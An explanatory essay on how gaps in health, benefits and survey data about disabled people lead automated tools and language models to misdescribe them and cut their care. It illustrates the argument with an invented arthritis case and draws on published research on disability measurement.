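# How incomplete information about disabled people leads AI analytics to misrepresent them and misallocate care and benefits

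## What the harms are and how information about disability can be incomplete

Health services and benefits agencies use software to help decide which disabled people get support, and how much. The software works from diagnoses, insurance claims, assessment forms and the notes nurses type after visits. Some disabled people hardly appear in these records. For many others, the records name a condition but include very little about what the person can do, or with whose help. As a result, the software may describe disabled people wrongly, and it may lead an agency to give them less support than they should have or to suspect them without good reason.

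Much of the evidence comes from Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, which the federal government and the states run together. States must pay for nursing-facility care but may choose whether to pay for most care at home. They most often pay for home care through waivers, which let a state set aside some of Medicaid's ordinary rules, support particular groups at home and limit the number of places. *Medicaid Home Care (HCBS) in 2025* (Mohamed, Burns and Watts, 2026) reports that 47 states have the most common type of waiver. It estimates that 5.1 million people used Medicaid home care of any type in 2023, compared with 1.4 million who used long-term care in institutions. Applicants for a waiver place must normally need the level of care that an institution would provide. Assessors judge this largely from activities of daily living, such as bathing, dressing,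 eating and using the toilet. There is no federal definition of the required level, so each state writes its own, as Osman, Paul and Weil explain in *Calculated Need*, a report for the research and advocacy group Upturn that compares five jurisdictions' rules.

### From a points rule to a language model

AI analytics is software that turns data about people into scores, categories or summaries for use in decisions, and much of it is simple. According to Osman and colleagues, every state uses automated tools to help decide who qualifies for home care, though they count spreadsheets and decision trees as automated tools. Upturn's fact sheet *Calculated Need* (2026) describes a very simple rule used in Missouri. An assessor goes through a long standard questionnaire with the applicant in person. The rule converts some of the answers into points and ignores the rest, and an applicant needs 18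 points to qualify.

One step up is the fitted weighted sum:

predicted hours = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a recorded fact about the person (1 if she needs help with bathing, 0 if she does not), and each b is the weight given to that fact. "Fitted" means that an analyst took past cases with known outcomes and chose the weights that bring the predictions closest to those outcomes, usually by minimizing the sum of squared errors. The outcome being predicted is called the target. A formula with past hours of care as its target predicts hours of care, even if the agency labels the result "need". The tool Idaho used to set care budgets, which became the subject of a court case, was a formula of this kind.

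Unlike the formula, a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can process free-text notes. If a nurse wrote that a patient needs lifting out of bed, the model may pick that up even though the spreadsheet has no column for it. But neither tool can use a fact that nobody wrote down. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) reports that a model answering health questions from people's records sometimes took the text at face value and gave advice after failing to detect that recent laboratory results or an allergy history were missing. Less often, it missed information that was in the records, including documented homelessness and food insecurity. Gaps are arguably easier to find in the formula's data, because an auditor can count the empty cells in a column, while a fluent summary doesn't show that anything is missing.

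### Two kinds of harm

The distinction between allocational and representational harms goes back to a 2017 conference paper, "The Problem With Bias", by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) probably states it most clearly. An allocational harm (some writers say "allocative") arises when an automated system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between social groups. A representational harm arises when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. For disabled people, allocational harms include lost care hours, refused benefits and unjustified investigation, while representational harms include false or belittling descriptions and not being mentioned at all.

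Misrepresentation and misallocation can each occur without the other. Crawford made the point about misrepresentation in a December 2017 keynote lecture, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, saying that representational harm "can take place regardless of whether resources are being withheld." *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2025), a review of 76 publications, describes an experiment in which people asked chatbots for stories with disabled characters. The chatbots kept leaving out characters with invisible or non-physical disabilities, even when explicitly asked to include them, which misrepresented disabled people without reducing anyone's care.

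In home care, two governments can reach different decisions about a person even when they have the same description of her. *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) reports that five eligibility rules gave significantly different results for the same person against the same federal requirement. Someone who qualifies in New Jersey might not qualify after moving to Washington, DC, because the two governments set different thresholds, though the description of her may be accurate in both places. Whether this is unfair is debatable. Osman and colleagues think it is, because they see the rules as a way to hold down spending, but a state official could reply that federal law leaves the threshold to the states. The same question arises with every allocational harm, since any programme with a limited budget turns somebody away.

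The two harms can also reinforce each other. In Crawford's example, from work by Latanya Sweeney, web searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks, and an employer who ran such a search might reject an applicant because of them. But a finding that software misdescribes disabled people does not prove that anyone lost a service, because proving that requires data on services. Researchers have often assumed the link between the two harms. Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that thirty gave allocational harm as a motive for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

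Researchers also disagree to some extent about who suffers a representational harm. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, hold that it is never a harm to a specific individual, because it concerns the standing of a group and so affects every member. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, hold that individuals can also suffer it if the system treats them badly as members of a group. On either view, a clerk's typing error in one disabled person's file is not a representational harm, but it becomes one when the same error is routine in disabled people's files. Corvi and colleagues' account of erasure is particularly useful for understanding incomplete records. In their account, a system erases people when it presents them as more alike than they are and so loses socially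 important differences. They add that erasure is hard to detect because there is often nothing to observe.

### Severe arthritis under three models of disability

What counts as a gap in a record depends on how one defines disability. Ruth, an invented example, is 58 and has severe arthritis in her hips, knees and hands. She lives alone on the third floor of a building without a lift. In the morning she cannot get out of bed without help, and a paid aide comes at eight. By the afternoon she can usually cross a room.

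The medical model places Ruth's disability in her joints. An assessor using it asks for the diagnosis, the scans and the list of drugs, and compares them with a set of qualifying conditions. *Definition drives design* (Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues, 2022), whose framework for designing such software starts from these models, notes that the medical model is still the main working definition in policy and medical practice across much of the global North. The model can miss disability or overstate it. The paper mentions a person with severe arthritis whose surroundings disable her considerably, but who gets no help from the state because she has no diagnosis that meets the formal definition. Someone diagnosed with chronic pain may meet the definition and yet, with the right medication and support, be barely disabled in daily life.

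Under the social model, disability arises from the fit between a person and her surroundings. Ruth's stairs and the height of her bed are part of her disability. If she moved to a ground-floor flat with a bed that raises itself, she would be less disabled, even though her joints would be the same. An assessor using this model needs functional information: what Ruth can do, with what help and in what surroundings. The World Health Organization's standard classification of functioning and disability draws mainly on this view. Agencies have found the model hard to put into practice, partly because their forms and procedures already use medical definitions. Some disability scholars also object that it gives too little weight to the body, such as the pain Ruth would still have in her hips on the ground floor.

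The relational model, which the disability theorist Alison Kafer set out in 2013, places disability in social and political relations. Ruth gets up in the morning because an aide arrives, because an agency pays the aide, and because disabled people campaigned for care at home. An assessor using this model would look at which services Ruth uses, which ones have turned her away, who else can help her, and what happens when the aide is ill. Newman-Griffis and colleagues knew of no AI system whose designers had explicitly followed this model.

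They do not recommend any of the three models as sufficient, and the models overlap, but each makes different facts worth recording. A file can contain everything a doctor needs to treat Ruth's arthritis and still have little of what somebody would need to decide how many hours of help she should get. Wang and colleagues count using the medical model without examining it as a harm in itself, because software can make one contested view of disability look like fact.

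### Four kinds of incomplete information

Ruth may be missing from the data. Newman-Griffis and colleagues imagine an agency that collects information on kerb cuts and stair-only entrances, but only around the homes of people who already receive disability benefits. Such data cannot help with a first application and are a poor guide to disabled people in general. Analysts may also remove disabled people's records after collection. Before fitting a model, they often remove outliers, meaning records far from the pattern of the rest, and a disabled person's record can easily look like one. In both cases, the weights in the formula are based on other people's data.

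Ruth could also be in the data without anyone having recorded the fact that matters. Clinicians write down what they need for treatment. If only they record a patient's priorities, using their own set questions, the result may differ from what the patient would say herself. Missing options on a form can also produce false answers. Wang and colleagues quote a person who had to name a type of disability from a list without depression, anxiety disorder or panic disorder, and who could get to the next page only by declaring no disability. Adding more people to the data may help when people are missing from it, but it doesn't solve this problem if the new records lack the same field.

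Another source of error is the proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of one that nobody recorded. Past spending stands in for need, arrests for crimes committed, and paid hours of care for hours of help required. Some proxies are accurate enough on average, but they cause problems when they are less accurate for some people than for others. If Ruth's sister got her up every morning without pay, Ruth's paid hours would make her seem to need little help. An ordinary measurement can also act as a proxy for disability. Wang and colleagues cite exam-monitoring software that has no field for disability but flags unusual eye movement as suspicious, which counts against students whose eyes move uncontrollably.

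Finally, an accurate record can become outdated before anyone uses it. A person's arthritis may flare or ease, or the husband who did the lifting may die. Whether the software uses the right information depends largely on the lookback window, the period of past records that a rule or model covers. A short window can miss a permanent condition that a doctor coded once, years ago, and had no reason to code again, while a long one can include a broken hip well after it has healed.

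These gaps also make the usual checks on whether a system works unreliable. Recall is the share of relevant cases that a system finds, and precision is the share of what it returns that is relevant. Suppose that 100 people in a database have a recorded need for help getting out of bed, and that software flags 80 people, 60 of them correctly. Its recall is 60 per cent and its precision is 75 per cent. If 50 more people have the same need but no record of it, and the software flags none of them, true recall is 60 out of 150, or 40 per cent. An evaluator who relies on the database will still report 60 per cent. Newman-Griffis and colleagues advise designers to favour recall where a human reviewer will read the results, since a reviewer can discard an irrelevant item more easily than find a missing one. The advice is sound, but it does not help the 50 people whose need was never recorded.

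### Ruth's hours, from the file to the cut

Suppose that Ruth's state sets weekly hours of home care with a fitted weighted sum:

hours = 8 + 4 × (arthritis diagnosis) + 6 × (help with bathing) + 10 × (help getting out of bed)

With all three facts on file, Ruth gets 8 + 4 + 6 + 10 = 28 hours, as she has for some years. An assessor used to visit each spring and tick the boxes. This year, to reduce visits, the agency fills in the files from clinic records. Ruth's clinic has her diagnosis, her drugs and an old referral for a bath seat, from which the agency infers that she needs help with bathing. The clinic has no record of how she manages in the mornings, because her appointments are at two in the afternoon, when she can walk in by herself.

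At this stage, the patient's file is missing a fact. The clinic's system has no field for help with getting out of bed, so the same fact is missing for every patient whose file the agency fills in this way. Patients who need very different help in the morning therefore look alike in their files. This erasure is a representational harm, even though no one has lost care or benefits yet.

The agency's software then treats the blank as a zero, a common shortcut its programmers chose, so Ruth's profile now falsely shows that she gets out of bed without help. The harm is again representational, and more definite than before, because this rule records everyone with an unrecorded need as not having that need. A language model writing the profile would do better if a nurse had mentioned the aide in a note. Without the note, it might produce a fluent paragraph about a woman with arthritis who manages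 with a bath seat. The agency could instead have treated the blank as unknown and had someone telephone Ruth, but that takes staff time, which the new procedure was meant to save.

The formula then gives 8 + 4 + 6 + 0 = 18 hours. Ruth learns by letter that she will lose ten hours a week, and her aide stops coming at eight. This is the allocational harm, and it is unfair because her needs are the same as last year and only the paperwork has changed. She now lies in bed until a neighbour can come up, and if that goes on for long, she may end up in the kind of institution the waiver is meant to keep her out of.

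The cut also hides the formula's error. Before the cut, an analyst comparing the formula's predictions with actual care would have found that Ruth received 28 hours when the formula predicted 18, and the ten-hour difference would have been a reason to look at her file. Now she receives 18 hours, so the prediction appears correct in the agency's data.

Ruth can appeal and may well win, which would repair the allocational harm to her. But unless somebody also corrects her profile, it will still show that she gets up by herself, and next spring's calculation will start from that error. The system will also still count other people's blank entries as zeros. Osman and colleagues make the same criticism of real appeals over home care, where a person can win her case without any change to the algorithm.

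## Conceptual analysis: how a definition of disability shapes a system

Ruth lost her hours after an agency decided to fill in its files from clinic records, which probably looked like a harmless saving. Newman-Griffis and colleagues make a general argument about such decisions in *Definition drives design*, a 2022 preprint published in *First Monday* in 2023. The paper is a conceptual analysis of how software for disability decisions comes to be biased, and its five authors did not test any software.

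The argument starts from four choices that designers make before they choose an algorithm. The scope is the problem the tool addresses and the settings where people will use it. The data are the records it will analyse. The use is its part in a decision, including who reads its output. The operational definition is the exact rule by which it turns the records into the thing it claims to find or measure. These choices require a view of which facts about a disabled person are relevant, so designers with the same brief but different models of disability will build different tools. When designers leave their model unstated, as they often do, they are likely to adopt the one their institution already uses, which is usually medical, and the tool will push decisions towards that model.

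Each choice can look neutral alone. An agency may pick medical records because they are the most complete records it has. It may have the tool look for impairments because that is what medical records describe, and give the results to assessors because assessors are short of time. The tool's analysis will then omit Ruth's stairs, though nobody decided that it should. Newman-Griffis and colleagues conclude that bias is not inherent in AI, since the designers could have chosen otherwise. They also think that engineers cannot remove it just by correcting the finished model. This seems right at least for incomplete information, because changing the model's weights cannot restore a fact that the designers left out.

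### Ruth's benefit claim under each model

One of the paper's two worked cases is a tool for government benefits. It searches everything an agency holds on a claimant, picks out the relevant evidence and shows it to a human assessor, with links to the source. The assessor decides eligibility because the authors think it would be inappropriate for software to do so directly. The table describes their three versions of the tool.

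| Choice | Medical model | Social model | Relational model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: what counts as relevant | Conditions and impairments | Limits on functioning, and barriers in the person's surroundings | Services, support and the gaps in them |
| Data | Medical records, application forms, commissioned expert assessments | Professional assessments of functioning, medical records, the claimant's own reports, sensors in and around the home | Health and social services records, social work assessments, the claimant's reports of the support she has |
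| Operational definition | Find descriptions of medical impairments | Find barriers to work and daily life | Compare the services and resources a person has with those she needs |
| Use | Match evidence to the medical criteria in the regulations; suggest more medical tests | Show what needs the barriers create; suggest a functional assessment or a self-report | Show which gaps money could fill; suggest other programmes |

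The paper does not list what each version would miss, but one can work it out for a claimant like Ruth. Suppose her file contains scans of her joints, a physiotherapist's letter about getting out of bed, her own account of using the stairs, and a care agency's log of the mornings when no aide was available.

The medical version would find the scans but miss the stairs and the log. If the scans fell just short of the criteria, it would suggest another scan, when a visit to her flat might be more useful. The social version would find the letter and the stairs. Because Ruth has an aide, it might treat getting out of bed as solved and miss how easily that arrangement breaks down. It could also underrate her pain. The relational version would find the log. But it depends on records of services, so a claimant who had never asked for help could appear not to need any. It might also miss the scans,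 and Ruth could then lose her claim under a law that requires medical proof.

The closest real system is probably IMAGEN, which some state examiners in the US use on claims for Social Security disability benefits. The Social Security Administration (2024) describes IMAGEN in its inventory of AI systems as a way to find "relevant clinical content in medical records", which is the same scope as the medical version. A tool with this scope is useful because one claimant's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages, around 80 per cent of them in an unstructured format, according to the *Phase One Report* (2025) of the National Academy of Social Insurance's task force on AI and disability benefits.

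### For whom, by whom and in place of what

Newman-Griffis and colleagues suggest that designers ask three questions about any data they plan to use. One is for whom the data was collected. This was the problem with the kerb-cut data, which covered only people already on benefits. Social Security's efforts to speed up claims raise a similar problem. In *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* (Robles, 2026), an official says the agency can now get complete, structured medical records within seconds or minutes. That helps claimants who have such records, but the National Academy of Social Insurance points out that people who are uninsured, homeless or far from a clinic may bring very little medical evidence. The agency also has a model that selects claims for quick approval when an award is highly likely and medical evidence is readily available.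 An outside evaluation found that the selected claims were mostly cancer cases and that Black and Hispanic claimants were underrepresented, though it did not establish that the model was biased.

Designers should also find out who recorded the data and from what perspective, and this applies to more than clinicians' notes. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sign language software, which developers have long tested on recordings of interpreters, many of them hearing. In a survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers in China, fewer than 10 per cent could fully understand the interpreters on television. Software could therefore score well on such recordings and still be of little use to deaf people.

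It also matters what the data are a proxy for. The paper's example is a physiotherapy record that groups patients by how intensive a treatment the therapist thinks would benefit them. Designers like to use such variables as targets, but a model fitted to this one predicts the therapist's judgement about treatment. A patient whose condition cannot improve might belong in the lowest group and still need more help at home than anyone else. A questionnaire item about difficulty with activities around the home would be a closer proxy for what a care agency wants to know.

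### Ninety per cent precision or 95 per cent recall

How a tool is used affects which of its errors matter most. Suppose Ruth's file holds 40 relevant passages and her agency can buy one of two tools. Tool A returns 30 passages, of which 27 are relevant. Its precision is 27/30, or 90 per cent, and its recall is 27/40, or 67.5 per cent. Tool B returns 80 passages, of which 38 are relevant. Its precision is 38/80, or 47.5 per cent, and its recall is 38/40, or 95 per cent.

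With tool A, the assessor reads three irrelevant passages and misses 13 relevant ones. With tool B, she reads 42 irrelevant passages and misses two relevant ones. Tool B's 50 extra passages may take her another half an hour to read, but she can discard the irrelevant ones. She cannot tell that a relevant passage is missing unless she reads the whole file, which the agency bought the tool to spare her. Newman-Griffis and colleagues therefore favour recall for tools with a human reviewer. They think precision may be the better choice when software selects people for a population study without such review.

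Tool B's advantage could be smaller in practice. The National Academy of Social Insurance cites an estimate that half the evidence in medical files repeats earlier visits, so some of the 13 passages that tool A missed may be copies of ones it found. An assessor with a long queue may also skim 80 passages less carefully than 30. The task force also warns of automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's output uncritically, and expects it to grow once staff move from testing a new tool to relying on it.

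A deeper problem is that both figures depend on which passages the evaluator judged relevant. An evaluator who used the medical model would have left the passages about Ruth's stairs and her aide out of the 40. If there are 20 such passages and tool B returns none of them, its recall across all 60 is 38/60, or about 63 per cent, and the vendor can still truthfully advertise 95 per cent. Unlike a need that nobody recorded, these facts are in the file, but the test does not count them as missed.

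### Invented tools and actual benefits law

The authors invented all the tools in the paper, chose mobility as a common example and left other kinds of disability to later work. They also accept that a team's definition of disability does not settle a tool's scope by itself. The invented examples support the claim that different definitions can lead to different tools from the same brief, but they cannot show that definitions explain harm in real systems. The paper has no count of wrongful refusals or overlooked evidence. IMAGEN's official description fits the argument but doesn't cover what examiners miss when they use it.

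Appeal outcomes are at best suggestive evidence of how a definition affects decisions. The National Academy of Social Insurance estimates that 48 per cent of the initial denials that claimants appeal end in an award. Some of those claimants may have lost at first because nobody looked for the right evidence, but others may have sent in more records or become more ill in the meantime. Researchers could separate these explanations by having assessors judge the same files using tools with different definitions and comparing their decisions.

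The designers of some benefits software don't choose a definition, because the legislature has already chosen one. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch municipality decide who can get welfare. Avola applies the written law as a set of rules, and legal experts check that the rules match the law.

The US Congress defined disability in similar detail. An adult must be unable to do "substantial gainful activity", which in 2026 means earning $1,690 a month or more ($2,830 for blind people). The cause must be a medically determinable impairment that has lasted or should last at least 12 months, or that is likely to end in death. According to Social Security's slides for the National Academies workshop *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record* (2026), the impairment must be established by objective medical evidence,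 meaning clinical signs or laboratory findings from an approved type of clinician. Neither the claimant's own account of her symptoms nor a diagnosis alone is enough. System designers cannot change these requirements, even if they prefer the social model.

The objection holds for that step of a claim but is much weaker for later steps. Once examiners have established an impairment, they consider all relevant evidence, including reports from the claimant and people who know her. Unless her condition matches or equals one on a list of especially severe impairments, they assess the most she can still do in a work setting. They then ask whether she could return to her past work or adjust to other work. For a child, they may look at six areas of functioning, such as moving about and self-care, and compare her with children of the same age who have no impairments. Examiners may legally use functional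 information at these steps, but a tool that searches only for clinical content may not show it to them. Where the law does prevent examiners from using functional information, Newman-Griffis and colleagues' criticism still applies, but to the legislature.

### Correcting the data or refusing the system

People who accept this analysis disagree about what to do next. Some want to correct the data. In *Disability data futures* (Newman-Griffis, Swenor and colleagues, 2024), Bonnielin Swenor argues that nobody can find or fix bias against disabled people without data that identify them, which surveys and health records often lack. In the same chapter, Denis Newman-Griffis proposes a health record that patients, clinicians and the people who help them would write together. Software would organise their accounts and show where they disagree. Ruth's record could then include both the clinic's note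 that she walked in at two in the afternoon and her own account of the morning.

Others hold that some systems should not exist. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review that compares software engineering with the human sciences, found this view in seven humanities studies and calls it ethical refusal. The studies argue that no design could make certain technologies, such as surveillance systems, fair. *Which Humans?* (2025) takes a milder position and recommends starting with the problem and exploring solutions that may or may not involve AI.

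Whether better data helps disabled people depends largely on what the system is for. If the agency's formula cuts Ruth's hours because one field is blank, filling in the field will help her, but if an agency wants software to find people to investigate, better data will let it watch them more closely. The social version of the benefits tool also raises this worry, since it may use sensors inside the claimant's home. The sensors would record Ruth's mornings, and she might reasonably prefer to fill in a form. Newman-Griffis and colleagues do not treat fuller information as good in itself. They mention the automated search of records in the UK that added people to the list of those advised to shelter at home from COVID-19. Being on the list gave people some protection from the virus, but it also increased the risk of harm from isolation and made it harder for them to work.

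Rejecting an AI tool also has drawbacks. Social Security had 1.216 million initial disability claims pending in July 2024, up from 523,000 in 2017, and the average wait for a first decision had risen from 110 days to 231. Human judgement varies widely, with some of the agency's judges allowing 10 per cent of appeals and others 90 per cent. The National Academy of Social Insurance concludes that agencies can use AI and manage its risks, provided that people make the final decisions. It also quotes a critic who says that AI systems for low-income people "almost never improve access to benefits or other opportunities", and it attributes the backlog mainly to a staff shortage, which software would not fix.

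The case for correcting a tool is strongest when it helps a person find evidence, because that person can check the results and fuller data usually helps the claimant. The case is weaker for tools that set budgets or pick out suspects. Agencies have sometimes given these up only after people challenged them in court. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of abandoned systems, includes Idaho's care-budget tool and SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud. By the time agencies gave up these systems, the software had already affected people, so there is a good argument for asking whether to build such a tool before asking how to build it.

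### What disabled people have changed in design

Both camps want disabled people involved, but in different ways. Newman-Griffis and colleagues want designers to include disabled people from the start and to pay them, since they already do a good deal of unpaid work on AI, such as reporting faults in screen readers. The chapter on data futures goes further and proposes letting disabled communities choose which problems AI should address. In practice, Tang and colleagues find, developers often limit disabled people to supplying data or commenting on a nearly finished system, and give them little say in how to collect or interpret the data. Late comments can also mislead developers. A deaf scholar cited by Tang and colleagues warns that many deaf people have put up with poor interpreting all their lives and may accept a poor signing avatar as one more style to get used to.

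Some evidence suggests that earlier involvement changes the resulting system. Tang and colleagues describe a project that surveyed blind and partially sighted people about what they needed to know about products, then relabelled existing image datasets to match the answers. Both general and specialist systems had often left out important details, such as nutrition labels. The project changed the data, but the software helps people shop and does not decide their benefits. *Participatory AI* (2025) presents five case studies of participation to illustrate a framework, not as evidence of effects.

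Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support, is the fullest recent example from public support. In September 2025 the scheme's agency chose an existing assessment, I-CAN version 6, for its new planning process. In the NDIS's *New tool to deliver simpler pathway to disability supports*, the head of the Centre for Disability Studies called it "the starting point" and promised to refine it with the disability community. The advocacy organisation People with Disability Australia (PWDA) welcomed its attention to personal and environmental factors and asked for disabled people to help design the pilots and the evaluation. Disabled people were therefore responding to a tool that already existed, although they could still hope to change it.

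The assessment is close to the social model. According to NDIS's *Assessments and Budgeting co-design working group meeting December 2025*, trained assessors interview people about 12 areas of life, including mobility, personal care and community life. Members heard that the tool was not a computer algorithm and that its results would inform budgets. That same month, Lyons (2025) reported in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* that staff had learned at an internal briefing that a computer program would generate funding and support plans they could not change. Both accounts can be true, because the interview and the budget calculation are separate steps. In Newman-Griffis and colleagues' terms, the agency could collect data under the social model but lose most of the benefit in the operational definition if the rule for converting answers into money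 leaves out half of them.

Participants seem to have seen this risk. In the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS new framework planning what we heard summary report* (2026), they asked to help design the process, check drafts and see how the government used their feedback. They also wanted to know how AI or other computer systems would help set budgets, and said they did not understand how the rules would decide funding. The agency later delayed the new planning process until 1 April 2027, citing the consultation in a statement quoted by commongrounddisability in *I Cannot With This I-CAN Plan*. Disabled people and their families therefore helped change the timetable, but the delay does not by itself change the budget rule.

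## Measurement studies: who is missing from surveys and health records

Governments use survey counts to plan services and distribute money. Researchers can estimate how many people a definition of disability leaves out by asking the same people questions based on several definitions and comparing the answers. The invented tools in *Definition drives design* could not provide this estimate.

### Three ways of asking

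Most federal surveys in the US identify disabled people with six yes-or-no questions from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The questions, known as the ACS-6, cover difficulty hearing, seeing, walking or climbing stairs, concentrating or remembering, bathing or dressing, and doing errands alone. Anyone who answers yes to at least one question counts as disabled.

The UN Statistical Commission established the Washington Group in 2001 to make national disability figures comparable. The group's Short Set shares five topics with the ACS-6 but asks about communicating instead of errands. People choose between no difficulty, some difficulty, a lot of difficulty and "cannot do at all", and the standard rule counts only the last two answers as disability. *Toward Disability Data Justice* (Zhuang and Goggin, 2025) cites a survey of 188 countries, of which 70 used the set.

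A survey can also ask people whether they consider themselves disabled. Someone with well-controlled epilepsy might say yes but answer no to all the other disability questions. A man who has gradually lost his hearing might not consider himself disabled, yet report difficulty hearing.

Ruth would probably say yes to the ACS-6 question about stairs, so a survey would count her. But neither set of questions covers whether she can get out of bed or who helps her. The questions are designed to count populations, and an agency could not work out a person's care hours from the answers.

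### Whom each measure misses

Hall, Kurth and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Measures Of Functional Difficulty With Self-Identified Disability*, asked 2,164 US adults aged 18 to 64 both sets of questions. All had already said that a physical or mental condition affected their daily activities or required them to use special equipment. The ACS-6 missed 422 of them, or 19.5 per cent, and the Washington Group set missed 43.1 per cent. The table shows the share missed for each type of main disability that people reported.

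| Main disability | Missed by ACS-6 | Missed by Washington Group set |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic illness | 31.6% | 53.4% |
| Mental illness | 22.7% | 58.7% |
| Neurological | 14.0% | 37.0% |
| Intellectual or cognitive | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Physical or mobility | 12.1% | 26.3% |
| Developmental | 11.6% | 34.9% |
| Sensory | 3.2% | 24.7% |

Many of those missed had serious conditions, including schizophrenia, multiple sclerosis and congestive heart failure. Hall and colleagues attribute this partly to the choice of topics and partly to the word "difficulty". A person who never uses stairs, or who has enough help with bathing, may truthfully report no difficulty. A survey can leave her out because her support works, and a planner might then conclude that fewer people need such support.

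When Hall and colleagues also counted "some difficulty" as disability, the Washington Group set missed only 4.4 per cent. However, everyone in the sample was disabled, so the study could measure recall but not precision, and it cannot show how many people without disabilities the lower threshold would wrongly count as disabled. The ACS-6 has a precision problem too. Hall and colleagues cite earlier research in which more than half of the people who answered yes to one of its questions did so inconsistently over time, some of them because their difficulties were temporary.

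The sample was also unusual, since the researchers recruited through more than seventy disability organisations and meetings and a crowdsourcing website. *Comparative performance of disability measures* (Landes, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in the National Health Interview Survey, which is nationally representative. Among people who said that one of eight conditions limited their activities, the ACS-6 identified 94.4 per cent of those with a hearing disability and 91.4 per cent of those with a vision disability, both of which are named in its questions, but 80.3 per cent of those with a mental health disability and 74.3 per cent of those with cancer. The Washington Group set identified fewer people in all eight groups, and fewer than half of those with mental health disabilities, cancer or diabetes.

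Rennane and Morris (2025), in *A comparative analysis of self-identification and functional measures of disability*, compared self-identification with two sets of survey questions, the Washington Group set and the ACS-6. They matched answers from 7,950 US adults in an online panel who had responded to all three measures in 2023. The Washington Group set classed about 10 per cent of adults as disabled, and the ACS-6 classed nearly 20 per cent. About 18 per cent considered themselves disabled, but they were often not the same people the ACS-6 had identified. Counting everyone who either met the ACS-6 definition or considered themselves disabled brought the total to 26 per cent.

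The people the Washington Group set missed generally had more than mild disabilities. Among those who called themselves disabled but fell below its threshold, 42 per cent received Social Security disability benefits, which means the government had already accepted them as disabled under its own strict test. Among people who met the threshold but did not call themselves disabled, 4 per cent received these benefits.

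Self-identification would be a poor replacement, however, because it missed about a third of the people the Washington Group set found and roughly 40 per cent of those the ACS-6 found. Women, Hispanic people and people in work were less likely to call themselves disabled, so an audit relying on self-identification would miss more of them. Rennane and Morris suggest choosing the measure to suit the purpose. Counting anyone who meets either definition gives the widest total, while people who meet both have the worst health and the most unmet needs.

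People whom a survey places in the same disability category may have very different conditions. Ne'eman (2026), in *Disability Diagnoses Identified by the American Community Survey 6-Question Sequence*, examined the conditions reported by 13,341 people who had answered yes to at least one ACS-6 question. Among those with difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions, the most common diagnosis was attention-deficit disorder at ages 5 to 21 (47 per cent), depression at 22 to 64 (24 per cent) and arthritis from 65 (17 per cent). Arthritis probably appears because many older people also had trouble walking. An auditor who reports a single error rate for "cognitive disability" averages across all these groups and could miss a model that fails only young people with autism.

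Some disabled people never get the chance to answer surveys. In *To Reduce Disability Bias in Technology, Start With Disability Data*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (a US digital rights group), Aboulafia, Bogen and Swenor (2024) point out that surveys often leave out people in group homes and prisons. Some questionnaires also do not work with the screen readers that blind people use. In Newman-Griffis and colleagues' chapter on data futures, Swenor cites a review of thirty nationally representative federal surveys, none of which had a protocol for making data collection accessible.

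The ACS-6 remains the US standard despite these faults. The Department of Health and Human Services made it the minimum standard for federal surveys in 2011. In October 2023 the Census Bureau proposed switching the American Community Survey to the Washington Group questions, which critics said would cut the official number of disabled people by nearly 40 per cent. The bureau dropped the plan in February 2024 after protests from researchers and disabled people. Landes and colleagues suggest keeping the ACS-6 for now and adding questions about developmental, mental health and physical health disabilities. Hall and colleagues propose asking whether a person has a condition that affects daily life, what it is, and when it began or how long it is expected to last.

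### A field that clinics rarely fill

Health records ought to be more complete than surveys, because a clinic can ask its own patients. The United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI) is a US government list of data that certified record software must be able to exchange. According to ASTP/ONC's *Draft USCDI v7 Overview* (2026), version 3 of the list, with 94 items, became mandatory on 1 January 2026. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists disability status and functional status among those items.

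The rule applies to what the software can exchange, and a clinic can comply without asking anyone about disability. Oshita, Studts and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Communication Disability Documentation and Accommodations in Primary Care*, write that most US health systems, hospitals and clinics do not routinely record whether a patient has difficulty hearing, speaking or understanding. They are running a trial in ten clinics to change this. Epic, which makes the record software all ten use, had announced a standard way to record disability, and several clinics waited for it. Epic did not release it in time, so the clinics had to build their own.

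Collecting disability data is somewhat more common among organisations that have taken an interest in it. In a survey of 21 health organisations by the US health-care quality organisation NCQA (2025), 56 per cent were making "some effort" to collect disability information from their members. The sample is too small to show much about the country as a whole, and "some effort" may cover only a small group of members.

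The standard is still changing. AHIMA's *HTI-5 Summary FAQ* (2025) describes a proposed rule that would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria for health record software and adopt version 3.1 of the list, which removes or revises the items on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. AAHD (2026), a US disability and health association, asked in April for the ACS-6 questions to be added to the list's patient demographics, but acknowledged that having difficulty with a task is not the same as identifying as disabled.

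Even where health records have a field for disability, it may hold very little information. CSTE's *DSWG Disability Core Surveillance Data* (2025) sets out the format for US reports of COVID-19 cases, in which disability is a yes-or-no risk factor and its type goes into a free-text box. An analyst can count the yeses but has to read or process the text to separate deaf patients from those who cannot walk. *Disability inclusion in the Brazilian health system* reports that Brazil's national health data have no marker for disability, so nobody can use them to compare disabled patients with others.

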